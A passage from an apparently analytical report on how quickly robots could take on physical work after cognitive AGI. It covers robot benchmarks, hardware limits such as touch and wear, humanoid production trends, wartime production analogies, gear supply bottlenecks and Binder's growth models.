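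Overall scores for robots vary widely with the standard applied. Robots failed at 88% of household tasks in Stanford's latest AI Index, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic, announcing an index of job tasks alongside Project Pilot, says that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks, but "mostly in limited settings", and success in such settings does not meet the capability milestone.

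### Holson's Olympics

In September 2025, Benjie Holson, the roboticist whose cost estimates appeared earlier, set 15 household challenges for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. A robot had to complete each one autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob | Push through a self-closing door (unclaimed) | Pull open and go through a self-closing door |
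| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key (strict version unclaimed) |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange by hand (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper | Wash a greasy pan |

Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Robots did nearly all of them within about three months, and Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits 11 of the 15 to one start-up, Physical Intelligence. Holson had assumed several tasks would need a sense of force, but the company's robots used only cameras. The unclaimed medals in the table are those he listed when he announced a second round.

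A medal requires only one good video, but *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded on 52% of attempts on average. Most tasks took under nine hours of new training data, which is very little, though the company collected it separately for each task. The results are therefore better evidence of how quickly a robot can learn a chosen chore than of whether it could do an unexpected one.

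The second round, in Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, is harder. Its tasks include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, putting on a duvet cover, turning to page 67 of a paperback and taking out the rubbish. Several require speed, which the first set did not. Binder reported in 2026 that none of the second-round tasks had been done. In August, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) described how humanoids at a sporting event broke sprinting records but struggled to hammer nails.

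### Data, simulators and the last few errors

Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to the shortage of physical data. To test how much robot experience matters, the company gave the same task-specific training to a general vision-language model with no earlier training on robot data. The model completed none of the tasks. This was good evidence against Binder's view in December 2025. Astra's results have since weakened that evidence, though Astra fails at much the same kind of fiddly work.

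How long the shortage lasts depends on how much data robots need. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Three such steps would turn nine hours into 9,000, and repeating that for 1,000 separate tasks would take nine million hours. At $30 an hour, the labour would cost $270 million, and 10,000 people working full time could finish in under six months. The number of steps is a guess, and the total excludes the cost of the robots, but the estimate suggests that a company with enough money could overcome a shortage of this size in a few years, even without help from AGI.

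Some evidence now suggests that skills learned in simulators carry over to real robots. 机器之心's *逼近GPT-6 Astra！韩松团队让Qwen3.8-27B在5090上操作机械臂，现已开源* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT trained a fairly small open model entirely in simulation, then connected it to a two-armed robot that it had never controlled. The model runs on a single consumer graphics card. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, up from none before the training, but a 60% success rate is still far too low for most jobs. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra itself to build simulated environments.

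Reliability may take longer to fix. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee points out that about ten years ago the software of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, handled 99% of cases correctly. People thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, but it proved very hard to predict how long that would take. That improvement means cutting errors from one in 100 to one in 10,000, which raises the success rate in the earlier example of a 100-step job from 37% to 99%. Holson similarly notes that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024.

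But driving may be a misleading precedent. A driverless car cannot stop safely just anywhere, and a mistake can kill someone, whereas a factory robot can usually stop when it runs into trouble. Binder argues that a process that works 99.9% of the time is good enough if the AI can recognise the exceptions and deal with them. Testing is also easier. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt lasts a minute, 100 robots could finish in five hours. They would have to repeat the test in many different places, and someone would have to fix any problems, but this is much less work than driving millions of miles. Homes are more like roads, since they vary more than factories and have children and pets in them.

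### How much time the controller could add

If Binder is right, controllers add at most a few months to the lag, roughly the time AI would need to learn each machine. The self-driving comparison implies a much longer lag. If robots that handle objects are now where Waymo was in 2009, and take the same 15 years, they will be ready in about 2041. If cognitive AGI arrives in 2030, the controller alone would then cause an 11-year lag. But Waymo's engineers did not have AGI's help, and Binder thinks a system with human-level intelligence would not need the custom software and maps that Waymo prepares for each new city.

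Holson's forecast lies between these positions. After seeing the results of his first round, he cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, or about 2032 at the earliest. That would mean a lag of four years or more if AGI arrived in 2028, but possibly none if it arrived in 2032, because ordinary progress in robotics might have produced capable home robots by then.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a delay of a decade or more is unlikely for slow work with rigid objects in plain view, which general models are already learning to do. The evidence against a long delay is much weaker for work that involves cloth, cables, tight fits or quick reactions. The capability milestone covers just over half of paid hours of physical work, so software could reach it without solving many of those problems.

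## Whether today's robot bodies are good enough

If someone released a controller tomorrow that could run any machine as well as a skilled person, existing machines could do most routine factory work, driving and digging. They would still be badly suited to work that people do by feel, in cramped spaces or in close contact with another person. Humanoids might also overheat or break down long before the end of a shift.

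How much the limits of today's robot bodies matter depends on which jobs the robots have to do. Binder considers the industries that build machines and concludes that "Hardware is not the bottleneck". In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks calls it fantasy to expect that within decades humanoids could take over manual jobs exactly as people do them now. Brooks has built robots for homes and factories since the 1990s, though his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids.

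### What teleoperation reveals about a body

If a robot can do a task under a person's control, its body is capable of that task. By this test, fairly simple bodies can do a lot. Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled machines. More recently, an operator in a virtual-reality headset used 1X's household humanoid to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently under human control. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* (2026) infers that Optimus's hardware was good enough for bartending but its software was not.

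A robot's success at one task is stronger evidence that its body is capable than that its software is. Software that folds a red T-shirt on one table may fail with a blue shirt on another, but Binder argues that a body that can fold some shirts can presumably fold others.

Teleoperation gives only a lower bound on a body's abilities, because the interface limits the operator. According to a list by Holson that Brooks quotes, operators usually feel no force at the robot's wrists and no touch at its fingers, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses from videos that they can position things only to within one to three centimetres. A controller connected directly to the motors might do more with the same hand. Manufacturers also have little reason to build a body that no software can use, so today's humanoids may be much less capable than what engineers could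 build.

Few companies pay people in poor countries to operate robots in rich ones, which seems odd if the bodies are already this capable. Binder says that remote control has been worthwhile only where a person could not be present. Rough arithmetic supports him. An operator who earns $5 an hour and works at a third of normal speed costs $15 for an hour's worth of human work. Under the earlier favourable assumptions for a $20,000 robot, the machine adds $7.80. The total of $22.80 is only about a quarter less than the American factory wage of $30.27, and the higher maintenance estimate raises it to about $38. The rarity of such jobs is therefore weak evidence that the bodies can't do the work, and somewhat better evidence that they are too slow or wear out too soon to do it cheaply.

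### The jobs in an economy that builds machines

To find out which bodies are missing, Binder starts with the US government's input-output tables, which list what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the machinery and buildings each industry owns. He replaces all the workers with computer chips and, for physical jobs, robot bodies costing $30,000 each. He then calculates which mix of industries would grow fastest if they put all their output into expansion.

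In the first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, construction grows from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Making the robots accounts for only 1.4% of output. Consumer goods and most services almost vanish.

Binder then examines the work in the industries that remain. O*NET, a US government database, breaks each occupation into detailed activities. He weights each activity by the number of people who do it, then sorts the activities by what a machine would need to do them. Manual work makes up 33% of the total. About half of that is in factories, 32% is outdoor field work and 18% is maintenance and repair. These three categories give the last three rows of this table.

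| Kind of work | Share of all labour | Likely replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed, or possible remotely | About 53% | Software |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | The same machine with sensors and an AI controller |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, drones or quadrupeds |
| Manual work in factories | About 16.5% | Arms, grippers and wheeled robots |
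| Manual work outdoors | About 10.5% | Mobile machines, many of them not yet designed |
| Maintenance, repair and some installation | About 6% | Humanoids or similar bodies |

The remote tasks are mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. Machine operation also needs little new hardware. Driverless haul trucks are increasingly common in mines, and some excavators, pile-drivers and cranes already work with nobody in the cab.

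The categories rest on Binder's judgment, and a single activity can include jobs that vary widely in difficulty. Repairing equipment might mean swapping a module at waist height or reaching behind a boiler to free a seized bolt. The shares are a useful guide to where the manual work is, but they don't measure how much of it a particular robot could do.

### Factories, building sites and repairs

Factories are the easiest place to do without human hands, because engineers can design the building, the machines and the flow of parts together. Setting up an industrial arm for a job now costs several times as much as the arm itself. A capable controller would remove most of that cost.

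Some factory work still requires dexterity, such as picking loose parts out of a bin or packing goods of different shapes. Binder points to recordings of teleoperated robots, made to train controllers, in which grippers much simpler than human hands do a fairly wide range of light work. The robots seldom use tools or apply much force, but specialised machines can often do those parts of the job. For example, automatic screwdriving stations detect a crossed thread from the resistance to turning, and ultrasonic welders splice wires. A person usually still feeds and positions the parts, but Binder considers that task coarse enough for existing grippers.

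Warehouses offer some evidence that a limited body is enough when the workplace suits it. Rivière and Denain describe Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that handles items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It can barely move around and works in an area closed to people, but it is still useful in a warehouse.

Machines already do most of the heavy work on building sites, but people still join buried pipes, tie reinforcing bars, and catch, align and bolt steel beams hanging from a crane. No robot on the market can take over all of this. Binder argues that nobody had a reason to build one, since a general construction machine would have stood idle without a clever controller. He suggests a small demolition robot with interchangeable tools for groundwork, and a boom lift with robot arms in place of the workers' basket. He expects ordinary engineering to be enough because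 the pieces are large and the work is coarse. His case is weaker for building sites than for factories, because he has not assessed the tasks one by one and someone would still have to develop arms that can withstand weather and dirt.

Repair work varies more, and the worker first has to reach the fault. Binder expects AGI to make the diagnosis and a somewhat humanoid body to do most of the rest, since people designed existing equipment for human reach. Some humanoids are cheap, such as Unitree's child-sized G1, which sells for about $13,500. But Binder has seen no demonstration of a humanoid digging or using a power tool. He attributes this to companies' focus on homes, where safety matters more than strength, and notes that some industrial arms can lift 2,300 kilograms.

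The comparison with industrial arms is too generous to humanoids, because an arm bolted to the floor can be as heavy as its makers like, while a humanoid has to carry its motors and battery and keep its balance. For jobs that require a hard push, Binder suggests that a robot could brace itself by clamping onto the structure or onto a heavy wheeled weight. A person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free.

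### The work that would resist

Binder guesses that if industry had to automate everything today, it would fail at a few percent of the work. The hardest tasks would be those done by touch because the work is out of sight, such as fitting a connector behind a flange or tightening a fastener inside a cabinet. He also lists routing cables and other floppy things, and the most dexterous handling. Robots could do another, larger share of the work, but only awkwardly, because the equipment and workplace are designed for human hands.

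Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires in a wire harness, the bundle of cables inside a car or other machine, but none can route a whole harness. Rivière and Denain looked for a robot that could connect the cables inside a PC case and found no attempts. In one study, a robot succeeded every time with four kinds of rigid connector, but each connection took 27 seconds and the sockets were easy to reach. Humanoids at the battery maker CATL plug in connectors on flexible cables, which can twist and sag, but those sockets are also easy to reach.

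Binder's percentages are shares of all labour, including paperwork, so a few percent of the total is a larger share of manual work. If the figure is 3%, today's robot bodies would be unable to do about a tenth of manual work. Industry can still expand while people are available to do that tenth. Self-sufficient AI would have no such help, so it would need either better bodies or equipment that never required anyone to work by feel.

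### Touch, and how much of it a robot needs

Brooks's argument implies that much more work would be hard to automate with today's robot bodies, at least if robots had to do it the way people do. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. They detect pressure, stretching of the skin and the vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

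Robot hands also have mechanical problems. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been robust, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. Most industrial robots still use suction cups or a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s.

Part of Brooks's argument is about the lack of recorded touch data for training. That lack would not limit the perfect controller imagined here, but even that controller could not respond to a slip that neither the hand nor the cameras could detect.

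Touch sensors are improving. *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a sensing skin that the company Touchlab has fitted to the fingertips of a robot hand made by Shadow Robot. In one experiment, Touchlab's sensing helped a robot hold a piece of melting ice. Touchlab's founder, Zaki Hussein, thinks slip detection may not always need the most elaborate hardware, which suggests a robot could manage with far fewer than 17,000 sensors. But he says extending the skin beyond the fingertips while keeping it durable is still a goal. Rich Walker, a director of Shadow Robot, would regard it as meaningful progress if a hand could reliably unscrew the lids of bottles of different sizes and materials.

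Binder accepts that robot hands are worse than human ones, but thinks most jobs don't require hands as good as a person's. Amputees farm, weld and do construction work with split-hook prostheses, two rigid fingers worked by a cable with essentially no sense of touch. People with numb fingertips can hold a brimming glass without spilling it. Even the woman in Johansson's film eventually lights the match. A robot that slow could still be useful wherever its time was cheap enough.

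These examples don't show that a robot could manage without any sense of force. The woman could still feel forces in her muscles and touch in the rest of her hand, and someone using a split hook can presumably feel the cable pull. Brooks raised another objection in reply to a reader. People without arms can live well, he wrote, but they cannot do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the work, and the makers of humanoids promise that no restructuring will be necessary.

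Binder is willing to restructure the work to suit robots. He notes that a robot doesn't have to grip and trigger a tool if an engineer mounts it directly on the robot's arm. New equipment could have cable runs that a machine can reach, pins that guide parts into place and connectors designed for robots. Instead of mending a machine where it stands, a robot could pull out the failed module and send it to a workbench, as airlines and data centres already do. Lee makes a similar concession in his conversation with Cotra. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with "bigger knobs".

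Brooks's evidence does not show that robot bodies are inadequate for new factories. But redesign takes time, and the first robot-friendly equipment would have to come from mines, power stations and factories built for people. The amount of difficult manual work would fall as new plants replaced old ones.

### Heat, wear and repair

Lee's objection about durability is harder to answer with a better layout. In his conversation with Cotra, he points out that a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot that had to go back to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be economical. He also suggests that steel and plastic may never match some advantages of living tissue, and that an alternative could take decades to develop. As an example, he says nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch, although aircraft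 outperform birds in some respects.

Some humanoids can't work for an hour without a break. When researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University teleoperated one, its motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes of continuous use. Understanding AI also cites Reyk Knuhtsen of SemiAnalysis, who says that a year or two ago Unitree's G1 could carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before resting for 30 to 60 minutes. It therefore worked at most about 14% of the time. The improved version can work for five to 15 minutes with a ten-minute rest, or 33% to 60% of the time. This is rapid progress, but well short of the 20-hour days that many cost estimates assume. The G1 is cheap, though, and better components might reduce the need for rest.

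Most of the manual work in Binder's economy doesn't require legs. An arm fixed to a factory floor can run on mains power and can't fall over, and a wheeled robot stays upright if its motors stop. Heat and balance matter most for work on stairs or rough ground.

Some faults appear only after long use. A few robots made by Agility Robotics began to collapse when they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up again. The company found that a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable. AGI might find the cause of such a fault faster than people could, but a robot would still have to take thousands of steps before the fault appeared.

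Testing a robot for the 12,000-hour working life used in the earlier cost example would take 500 days of continuous running. Running a thousand robots at once would expose common faults sooner, but none would reach 12,000 hours any earlier. Engineers can shorten the tests by adding heat or heavier loads, though they may then miss faults nobody expected. Companies would not have to wait for the results if robots were cheap enough to replace, and Binder expects designs to keep improving while factories scale up production. Much of the testing could therefore overlap with the years needed to manufacture the robots.

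### Care, homes and old buildings

Binder's conclusion that missing bodies would add little delay applies to an economy that builds machines. The capability milestone also includes physical work in services, such as care for the elderly. Robots doing that work would have to handle frail patients as they are, whereas engineers can redesign a pump so that a robot can lift it out.

Existing robot bodies look least adequate for care work. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. In another post from mid-2026, he says that nobody has yet given such a demonstration of a robot doing even one physical task of elder care, such as helping someone into bed or washing them. This lack reflects weak software as well as weak bodies, but a care robot would also have to be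 safe while touching the person.

A legged humanoid that loses power will fall over, and Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized one while it is walking. He calculates that a robot twice as tall, long and wide must put at least eight times as much energy into its movements, so the safety of small humanoids is weak evidence that large ones are safe. Understanding AI reports that Agility keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from workers. 1X has made its household robot light and flexible to reduce the risk of injury, but will still exclude families with young children from its first home trials.

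The evidence for ordinary homes varies by task. Teleoperation has shown that existing bodies can fold clothes and load a dishwasher, and a slow robot is still useful if the owner is out. But Brooks says no laboratory has demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps, and that the homes in humanoid videos are more like film sets.

Old buildings pose much the same problem for repair robots. Lee mentions workers who move through crawl spaces to connect fibre-optic cables or climb telephone poles to replace them. Binder concedes that some work of this kind will remain manual for a while, and suggests that owners may replace some old equipment instead of repairing it. Replacement is practical for a pump or a control cabinet, but much less so for the wiring of an occupied house.

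Brooks expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes they will be by 2040. If cognitive AGI arrived in 2030, robots could take up to ten more years to do work that depends on such hands, even with a perfect controller. AGI could shorten that delay by helping to design the hands, which Brooks's dates don't assume. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra says she would want to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If someone could, the remaining problem would be cost, and demand for AGI-controlled robots could fund mass production. If nobody could at any price, the delay would depend on how quickly AGI could solve the problems of touch, strength and wear.

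## How long it takes to build millions of robots

Capable robots would have little effect on an economy until manufacturers had built millions of them, which takes factories, trained staff and many gears. In their April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly ordinary people and companies could do this. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks at a fraction of the cost of a human worker. Employers would then want almost unlimited numbers of them, a jump in demand that economists call a demand shock. Lack of money would no longer hold manufacturers back.

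Denain and Rivière approach the problem by looking at how fast the output of robots and wartime goods has grown, and by working out which factories and parts robot makers would need.

### Robot production today

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
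| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Humanoids are the rarest type, but their production has been quadrupling every year. If that continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in 2031.

Denain and Rivière do not trust the growth trend in humanoid production to continue, because going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most current buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. Still, the trend is some evidence of how fast production can grow. Manufacturers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines, because they have not needed them, and investing in them could keep output growing.

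Quadruped robots are a better guide, because customers buy them for inspection and security work. Chinese manufacturers now sell basic models for about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges. Later growth can be slow, as it has been for robotic arms. Manufacturers were already making arms in large numbers in the 1990s, and output has grown slowly since, except for a spurt in the 2010s when Chinese manufacturing expanded.

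The latest figures suggest that humanoid output is growing slightly more slowly than the trend. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint's third-quarter count of just over 16,000, which brings the nine-month total to more than 38,000.

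To keep doubling every six months, output would have to reach 64,000 in 2026, including about 26,000 in the fourth quarter. If fourth-quarter output only matches the third quarter's, the total will be about 54,000 and the doubling time will be about seven months. Third-quarter output was about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half, which implies a doubling time of about eight months, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown.

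Other counts for the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites counts of 19,100 worldwide and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, gives a figure of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a count of more than 40,000 from a Chinese industry body. The highest count is about twice the lowest, which shifts the date at which output reaches the millions by only one doubling, or six to nine months.

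Few of these robots replace manual workers. Counterpoint found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and data collection. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and other public places. These sales show that suppliers can increase output quickly, but they are weak evidence of whether employers would buy humanoids by the million.

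Market analysts expect growth to slow. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030, which implies a doubling time of about 15 months from a 2026 total of 54,000. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 a year in China by 2030, not counting robots that companies build for their own use (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026). The research firm Omdia forecasts that the world total could pass a million a year by the early 2030s (Fortune, 2026). These forecasts are for a market without a demand shock.

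Companies' own targets are higher. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, Binder notes that Tesla has talked about converting one of its car lines to make a million Optimus robots a year. Figure and 1X have opened factories that could each make about 10,000 robots a year, and plan to reach 100,000 within a few years. Binder is sceptical because Tesla also promised 10,000 robots for 2025. By Omdia's count, Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer that year.

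### From thousands to millions

If output doubles at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach a target is:

Years = doubling time in years × log₂(target output ÷ starting output)

Increasing output from 16,000 humanoids a year to ten million would take 9.3 doublings, a factor of 625. The table shows how long that would take from 2025, and how long it would take to build 100 million robots in total.

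| Doubling time | Years until output is 10 million a year | Total built by then | Years until total built is 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 | 13 million | 6.1 |
| 9 months | 7.0 | 17 million | 8.9 |
| 12 months | 9.3 | 20 million | 11.6 |
| 24 months | 18.6 | 34 million | 21.7 |

Robots' effect on the economy depends on how many are at work. If output at least doubles every year, at least half of all robots ever built date from the latest year, so the total is no more than about twice that year's output. By the earlier estimate, doing a tenth of physical work would take somewhat under 100 million robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts that cumulative humanoid installations will pass 100,000 by 2027, about a thousandth of the number needed.

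Some of the robots will also wear out. If a robot lasts 20 months, as in the earlier example of a 12,000-hour machine, and output doubles every year, almost a third of all the robots ever built will have worn out at any given time. If output doubles every six months, about a tenth will have. Wear therefore matters most after growth slows, when a growing share of factory output goes to replacements.

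### What wars did to production

Denain and Rivière looked for cases where demand for a complex product suddenly jumped, and compared how fast output grew before and after. A growth factor of 2 means output doubled in a year. The last column divides the growth factor after the jump by the one before it.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
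| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Drones flown by video link, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the most comparable cases that a demand shock could multiply the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped output, for example, now multiplies by about 2.3 each year, and a shock would raise that to between 3.2 and 5.1. They estimate that quadruped output would then double every five to eight months, and output of the more mature types of robot every 10 to 16 months.

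One estimate for humanoids assumes that growth slows to a nine-month doubling time by the end of 2027, when output would be about 200,000 a year. Output would then be growing 2.5-fold a year, and a shock would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years at the faster rates, output would be roughly 10 to 30 million a year.

Wartime production may be too optimistic a comparison, because governments could order car factories to make tanks and then buy every tank, while robot makers would have to persuade customers. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. The comparison could also be too pessimistic, because a machine that could replace manual workers would be worth far more than tanks or shells, and investors might spend more to build it. Ukraine's drone makers started in small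 workshops and were soon making over two million drones a year, but a drone is much easier to build than a humanoid.

### Factories and staff

Robot output can't rise much above its existing trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could realistically be built in six to nine months if money were not a constraint, though most Chinese factories take 10 to 12 months. Comparable projects outside China usually take two years or more.

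Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford switched a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. But the Chinese building times matter most, because Chinese companies made more than 97% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A Western government that refused to import Chinese robots might have to wait longer.

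Denain and Rivière estimate the factory space needed to make ten million humanoids a year using RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by Agility Robotics. Its target is 10,000 robots a year, but they assume it could make 6,000, or about 0.09 per square foot, which is close to the figure for car factories. At that rate, ten million robots a year would need about 110 million square feet, roughly the area of 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

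RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so this estimate depends on efficiency that no humanoid factory has yet achieved. The estimate's match with car factories is the better evidence for it.

Denain and Rivière estimate that building the plants would take about 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The estimate for running them could be too low, because RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and the same number per square foot would mean nearly 800,000 across all the plants. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but even 800,000 is a small workforce for an industry whose product could replace millions of workers.

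### Gears and other parts

Most of the parts in a robot are plentiful. Manufacturers already make about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Brooks, who is generally pessimistic about humanoids, agrees that cheap parts have made robots easier to deploy. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025) lists cameras and motion sensors developed for smartphones, motors and batteries from electric scooters, and $3 processors from household appliances.

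The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, sets of gears between a motor and a joint. A small motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so the motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière's reference design uses six planetary reducers, for joints such as the hip, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbow. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids of this design.

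| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply could support | Increase needed for 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
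| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2 times |

These limits assume that humanoids get the entire world supply, so the real ones are lower. But public data on some parts is patchy, and Denain and Rivière think the supply of motors, sensors and screws is probably larger than their figures. The table also shows that building ten million humanoids a year would require makers of at least half a dozen parts besides reducers to expand production.

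If humanoid output is about 54,000 this year and keeps doubling every nine months, it will not reach the limit of 500,000 a year until 2029. Reducer makers can use that time to expand. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because they have to be accurate to micrometres, not nanometres, and don't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. After a demand shock, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

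Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied this hand design, each robot might need three or more times as many reducers as the reference design. Many of these would be very small, and existing suppliers may not have the capacity to make them. Robots with simple grippers would be quicker to produce and could do much of the factory and warehouse work that robots are likely to do first.

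### Three years after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario in which demand jumps at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. The table shows the annual production rate at the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very difficult |
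|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Building more than 15 million humanoids would take unusual luck, especially with reducers, and would probably require robots with simple hands. The estimates for humanoids are lower than those from the wartime comparison because building factories and expanding the supply of parts takes time.

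Doubling times give a rough check on these figures. To reach three million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, output would have to double about every nine months from 2025 onwards. To reach ten million, it would have to double about every seven. The industry has come close to that pace in 2026, but would have to sustain it until output was hundreds of times larger than in 2025.

Even in the ten-million case, the fleet would be small at first. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year to ten million, factories would build about 7.5 million humanoids in the three years after the shock. If output then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million about six years after the shock.

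Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion of robot production, but cognitive AGI could presumably speed it up by helping to design factories, find suppliers and train staff. Robots that help to build other robots could also speed it up, though Denain and Rivière mostly set this aside. They expect it to matter only after the first few waves of production, so it would speed up production in the later years more than in the first two or three.

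### Binder's estimate of several years

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder assumes that robots and AI can already do all the work, and asks how long the economy would take to reach its maximum growth rate. It would be short of machinery and metal as well as robots, because today's American economy makes too little of all three to expand rapidly.

He begins with a simple model. The automated part of the economy reinvests everything it produces, so its capital grows at a rate g. The rest of the economy, with a constant output Y, also invests a share s of that output in it every year. After t years, the automated part has this much capital:

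K = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated part produces as much as the old economy. If it takes k dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, that happens when K = kY, or after T years:

T = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gk ÷ s)

The United States puts about 13% of its output into buildings, equipment and other physical capital. If all of that investment went to the automated part of the economy, the whole economy would double in about five years. If only 0.1% of output went there, doubling would take about 12 years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only seven years because the automated part soon generates most of its own investment.

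Binder's fuller model divides the economy into 71 sectors and finds the fastest way to expand them without reducing anyone's current consumption. Machinery and metal production double within months. Energy grows the slowest of the essential sectors, because it is already large and power stations are expensive, so Binder uses it to measure the size of the whole economy. If machines keep their current hours, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again less than two years later. Running everything around the clock cuts the time to the first doubling to 2.4 years.

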